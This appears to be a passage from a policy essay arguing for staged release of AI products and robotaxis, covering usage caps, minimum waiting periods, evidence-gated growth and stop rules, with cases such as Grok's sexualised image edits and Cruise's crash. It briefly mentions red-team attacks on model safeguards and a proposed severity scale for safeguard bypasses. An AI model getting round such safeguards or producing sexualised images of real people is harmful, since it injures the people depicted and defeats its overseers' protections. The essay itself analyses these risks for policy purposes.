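OpenAI makes a similar case for releasing a series of increasingly capable models. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, to arrive suddenly. OpenAI now expects gradual improvements and wants to learn from each model how to make the next one safer. It says this iterative deployment will also "give society time to adapt to changes", and that under this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

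OpenAI said in an earlier statement that staged release gives people and institutions time to experience the technology's benefits and drawbacks, adjust the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. Schools, for example, could not have written sensible rules about chatbots before students had used them.

OpenAI now describes its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees. According to The Decoder, he argues that releasing GPT-2 gradually was already a form of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts thought it sensible given what people knew in 2019. OpenAI began the release without knowing what it would find, so the lack of obvious misuse doesn't prove that the caution was unnecessary.

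Waymo limits how many people use its service, while OpenAI's iterative deployment treats each new model as a stage and can release it to all users at once. Society then has until the next model to adapt. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July 2026, and by 9 September OpenAI was discussing the capabilities of a newer model, Astra. A company can correct a security filter in two months, but an investigation like Ofcom's into Grok takes much longer.

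OpenAI has acknowledged a more extreme version of this problem. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, OpenAI expects that ordinary regulation may not be able to do much. It proposes close coordination between governments instead. OpenAI is describing future AI rather than today's chatbots, but it accepts that gradual releases help only if society can keep up with them.

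The argument against staged release therefore holds for a company that opens each product to everyone within days and plans to fix whatever goes wrong. But staged release is still possible, because an AI company can limit access for months. Whether a company should do so depends on the downsides of the delay.

### The costs of waiting

Limited access keeps a useful product from people who could benefit from it. OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 limits but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and from people who defend computer networks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing or were about to, so by that estimate at least 99.9% of those who needed such tools were still waiting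 for them.

Robotaxis have the same problem if Waymo is right that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. A needless delay would then leave people in more dangerous cars.

Competitors may release similar models while a developer holds its own back. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Little more than three weeks later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. If Anthropic had held its model back for a year, it would have had to rely on its rivals to be equally careful.

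Competitive pressure is a good reason for common rules, because a requirement that applies to every leading company removes much of the disadvantage of waiting, at least within one country. Competition is a poor excuse in the Grok case. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused nearly all the sexualised edits that Reuters requested, so xAI was not trying to match a feature that its main rivals already offered.

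A third drawback is that a company can draw the wrong conclusions from a small trial. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software and made them meet security requirements. They were well suited to finding flaws, but Anthropic could not learn from them how criminals would use Fable 5 or how ordinary customers would react to its safeguards. It tried to make up for this by having outside testers attack the safeguards. A trial with a random sample of ordinary accounts would show everyday use better, but if the model is dangerous, the sample might include an attacker.

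Policymakers face a similar problem when they decide whether to require such delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

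By Anthropic's account, the US government was wrong to stop Fable 5. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter. In the Grok case, however, millions of images appeared before any restriction, so waiting was the greater mistake. Fast growth makes waiting more harmful because more people are exposed while officials gather evidence. A temporary limit is a reasonable compromise because it reduces exposure and officials can change it as they learn more.

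### Caps on use

AI companies already have the technical means to cap the number of users or the amount of use. Epoch AI notes that they commonly restrict how many requests a customer can make per minute or per day.

In the Grok case, a cap on total output would have prevented most of the harm. If X had held Grok's account to its pre-surge rate, the account would have posted 93% fewer images over the next nine days. With the same share of sexualised images, there would have been about 130,000 to 200,000 of them instead of millions, which is still a serious failure. A per-user limit would have been less reliable because many accounts can target the same victim.

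If a cap had limited Cruise to 100 affected cars instead of 950, a second such crash would have been about a tenth as likely during the three weeks between the first crash and the suspension. The smaller fleet would also have made the first crash less likely.

X or Cruise could have imposed these caps without waiting for a regulator. California already uses permits to control where robotaxis carry passengers, and could probably limit fleet size the same way. Neither California's AI law, SB 53, nor New York's RAISE Act limits how many users an AI product can have. AI companies' caps are mostly voluntary, and a company that sets one to save computing power can remove it as soon as it has more chips.

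### Minimum waiting periods

A minimum waiting period guarantees time between a limited release and a general one. If X had tested its image-editing button with a small group for 30 days, and someone had looked at the pictures, it would almost certainly have found the problem. Sexualised pictures were so common that a few dozen images would have been enough to reveal it.

Waiting would have been less useful for Cruise because its fault was so rare. At 100 miles per car per day, 950 cars would drive about 2.9 million miles in 30 days. By Cruise's own estimate of how often the fault would cause a serious crash, those cars would have only a 3% to 25% chance of having one in that time, and a small test fleet would have almost no chance.

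The US government has introduced a voluntary review of powerful AI models, but it sets no minimum waiting period. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order in June asked agencies to set up a system in which companies could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before wider release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the original proposal was 90 days. The White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version had the shorter period.

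The order also disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the voluntary system because the White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, but its pledge sets no minimum number of days.

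The European Union's AI Act requires safety testing for the most powerful models, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A company can meet a testing requirement without waiting a fixed time before release. In the same report, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said the US government needed the power to block models that pose an unacceptable national security risk.

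California comes closest to requiring robotaxi companies to wait, since they must test before offering full service, but the length of that wait varies widely.

### Growth tied to evidence

Staged release requires a company to show good results at one level of use before moving to the next. The confidence horizon is one way to set the size of each step. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies or regulators could use their method to decide whether to allow another year of operation, and that insurers could use it to set premiums. An insurer could slow a fleet's growth without any new law by charging more if the company expanded faster than its safety record justified.

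In January 2026, Austin was still recording cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In February, Waymo invited its first riders in San Antonio, another Texas city. A rule could have kept Waymo from opening in new cities until its cars passed an agreed test with school buses. A narrower rule could have restricted new service only during school travel hours.

X could have given Grok's editing button to 1% of users and widened access only if reviewers found almost no sexualised pictures of real people. The feature would have failed at that first stage. But a staged release catches a harm only if the test measures it, and OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update did not measure the right thing.

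California's robotaxi permits partly work this way, but AI companies mostly set such requirements for themselves. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company required its Astra model to pass an alignment test before more of its staff could use it. The test checks whether the model follows human intentions. A regulator could require similar checks before each public expansion, but it would need enough expertise to tell whether the company had chosen a meaningful test.

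### Stop rules agreed in advance

A stop rule names an event and commits the company to pausing the product if it happens. The company makes the difficult decision before it has a surge in users to protect. If X had agreed to switch off image editing after confirming a pattern of sexualised images, it could have done so on 2 January. That would probably have prevented more than half of the images.

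Cruise could have promised to suspend driverless service after any crash that seriously injured someone, until it and the DMV had reviewed the complete video. Its cars would then have stopped on 3 October instead of three weeks later. The promise would also have removed Cruise's reason to delay telling the DMV about the dragging, since the cars would already have been off the road.

The DMV can suspend a robotaxi permit, but that power doesn't commit it to stopping the cars after any particular event. The US government used export controls to stop Fable 5 ten days after an executive order disclaimed any power to license AI models. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but wants a clear process based on technical evidence. It points out that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a way around a model's safeguards is serious enough to justify intervention.

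Anthropic is drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under its proposal, a bypass would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, helped with many kinds of attack, and was easy to find and turn into a real attack. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary countermeasures in place as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a method that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, and starting countermeasures at that point would be very late.

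OpenAI has a broader commitment. Lehane writes that the company will slow or stop development or release when it can't reduce an unacceptable risk, as its safety policy requires. He also acknowledges that leading AI companies largely set their own rules for these risks, and calls for shared standards on when to stop. SB 53 gives such policies some legal force in California by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. But a company can comply with SB 53 without any rule for when to stop development or release over the kind of harm that Grok caused.
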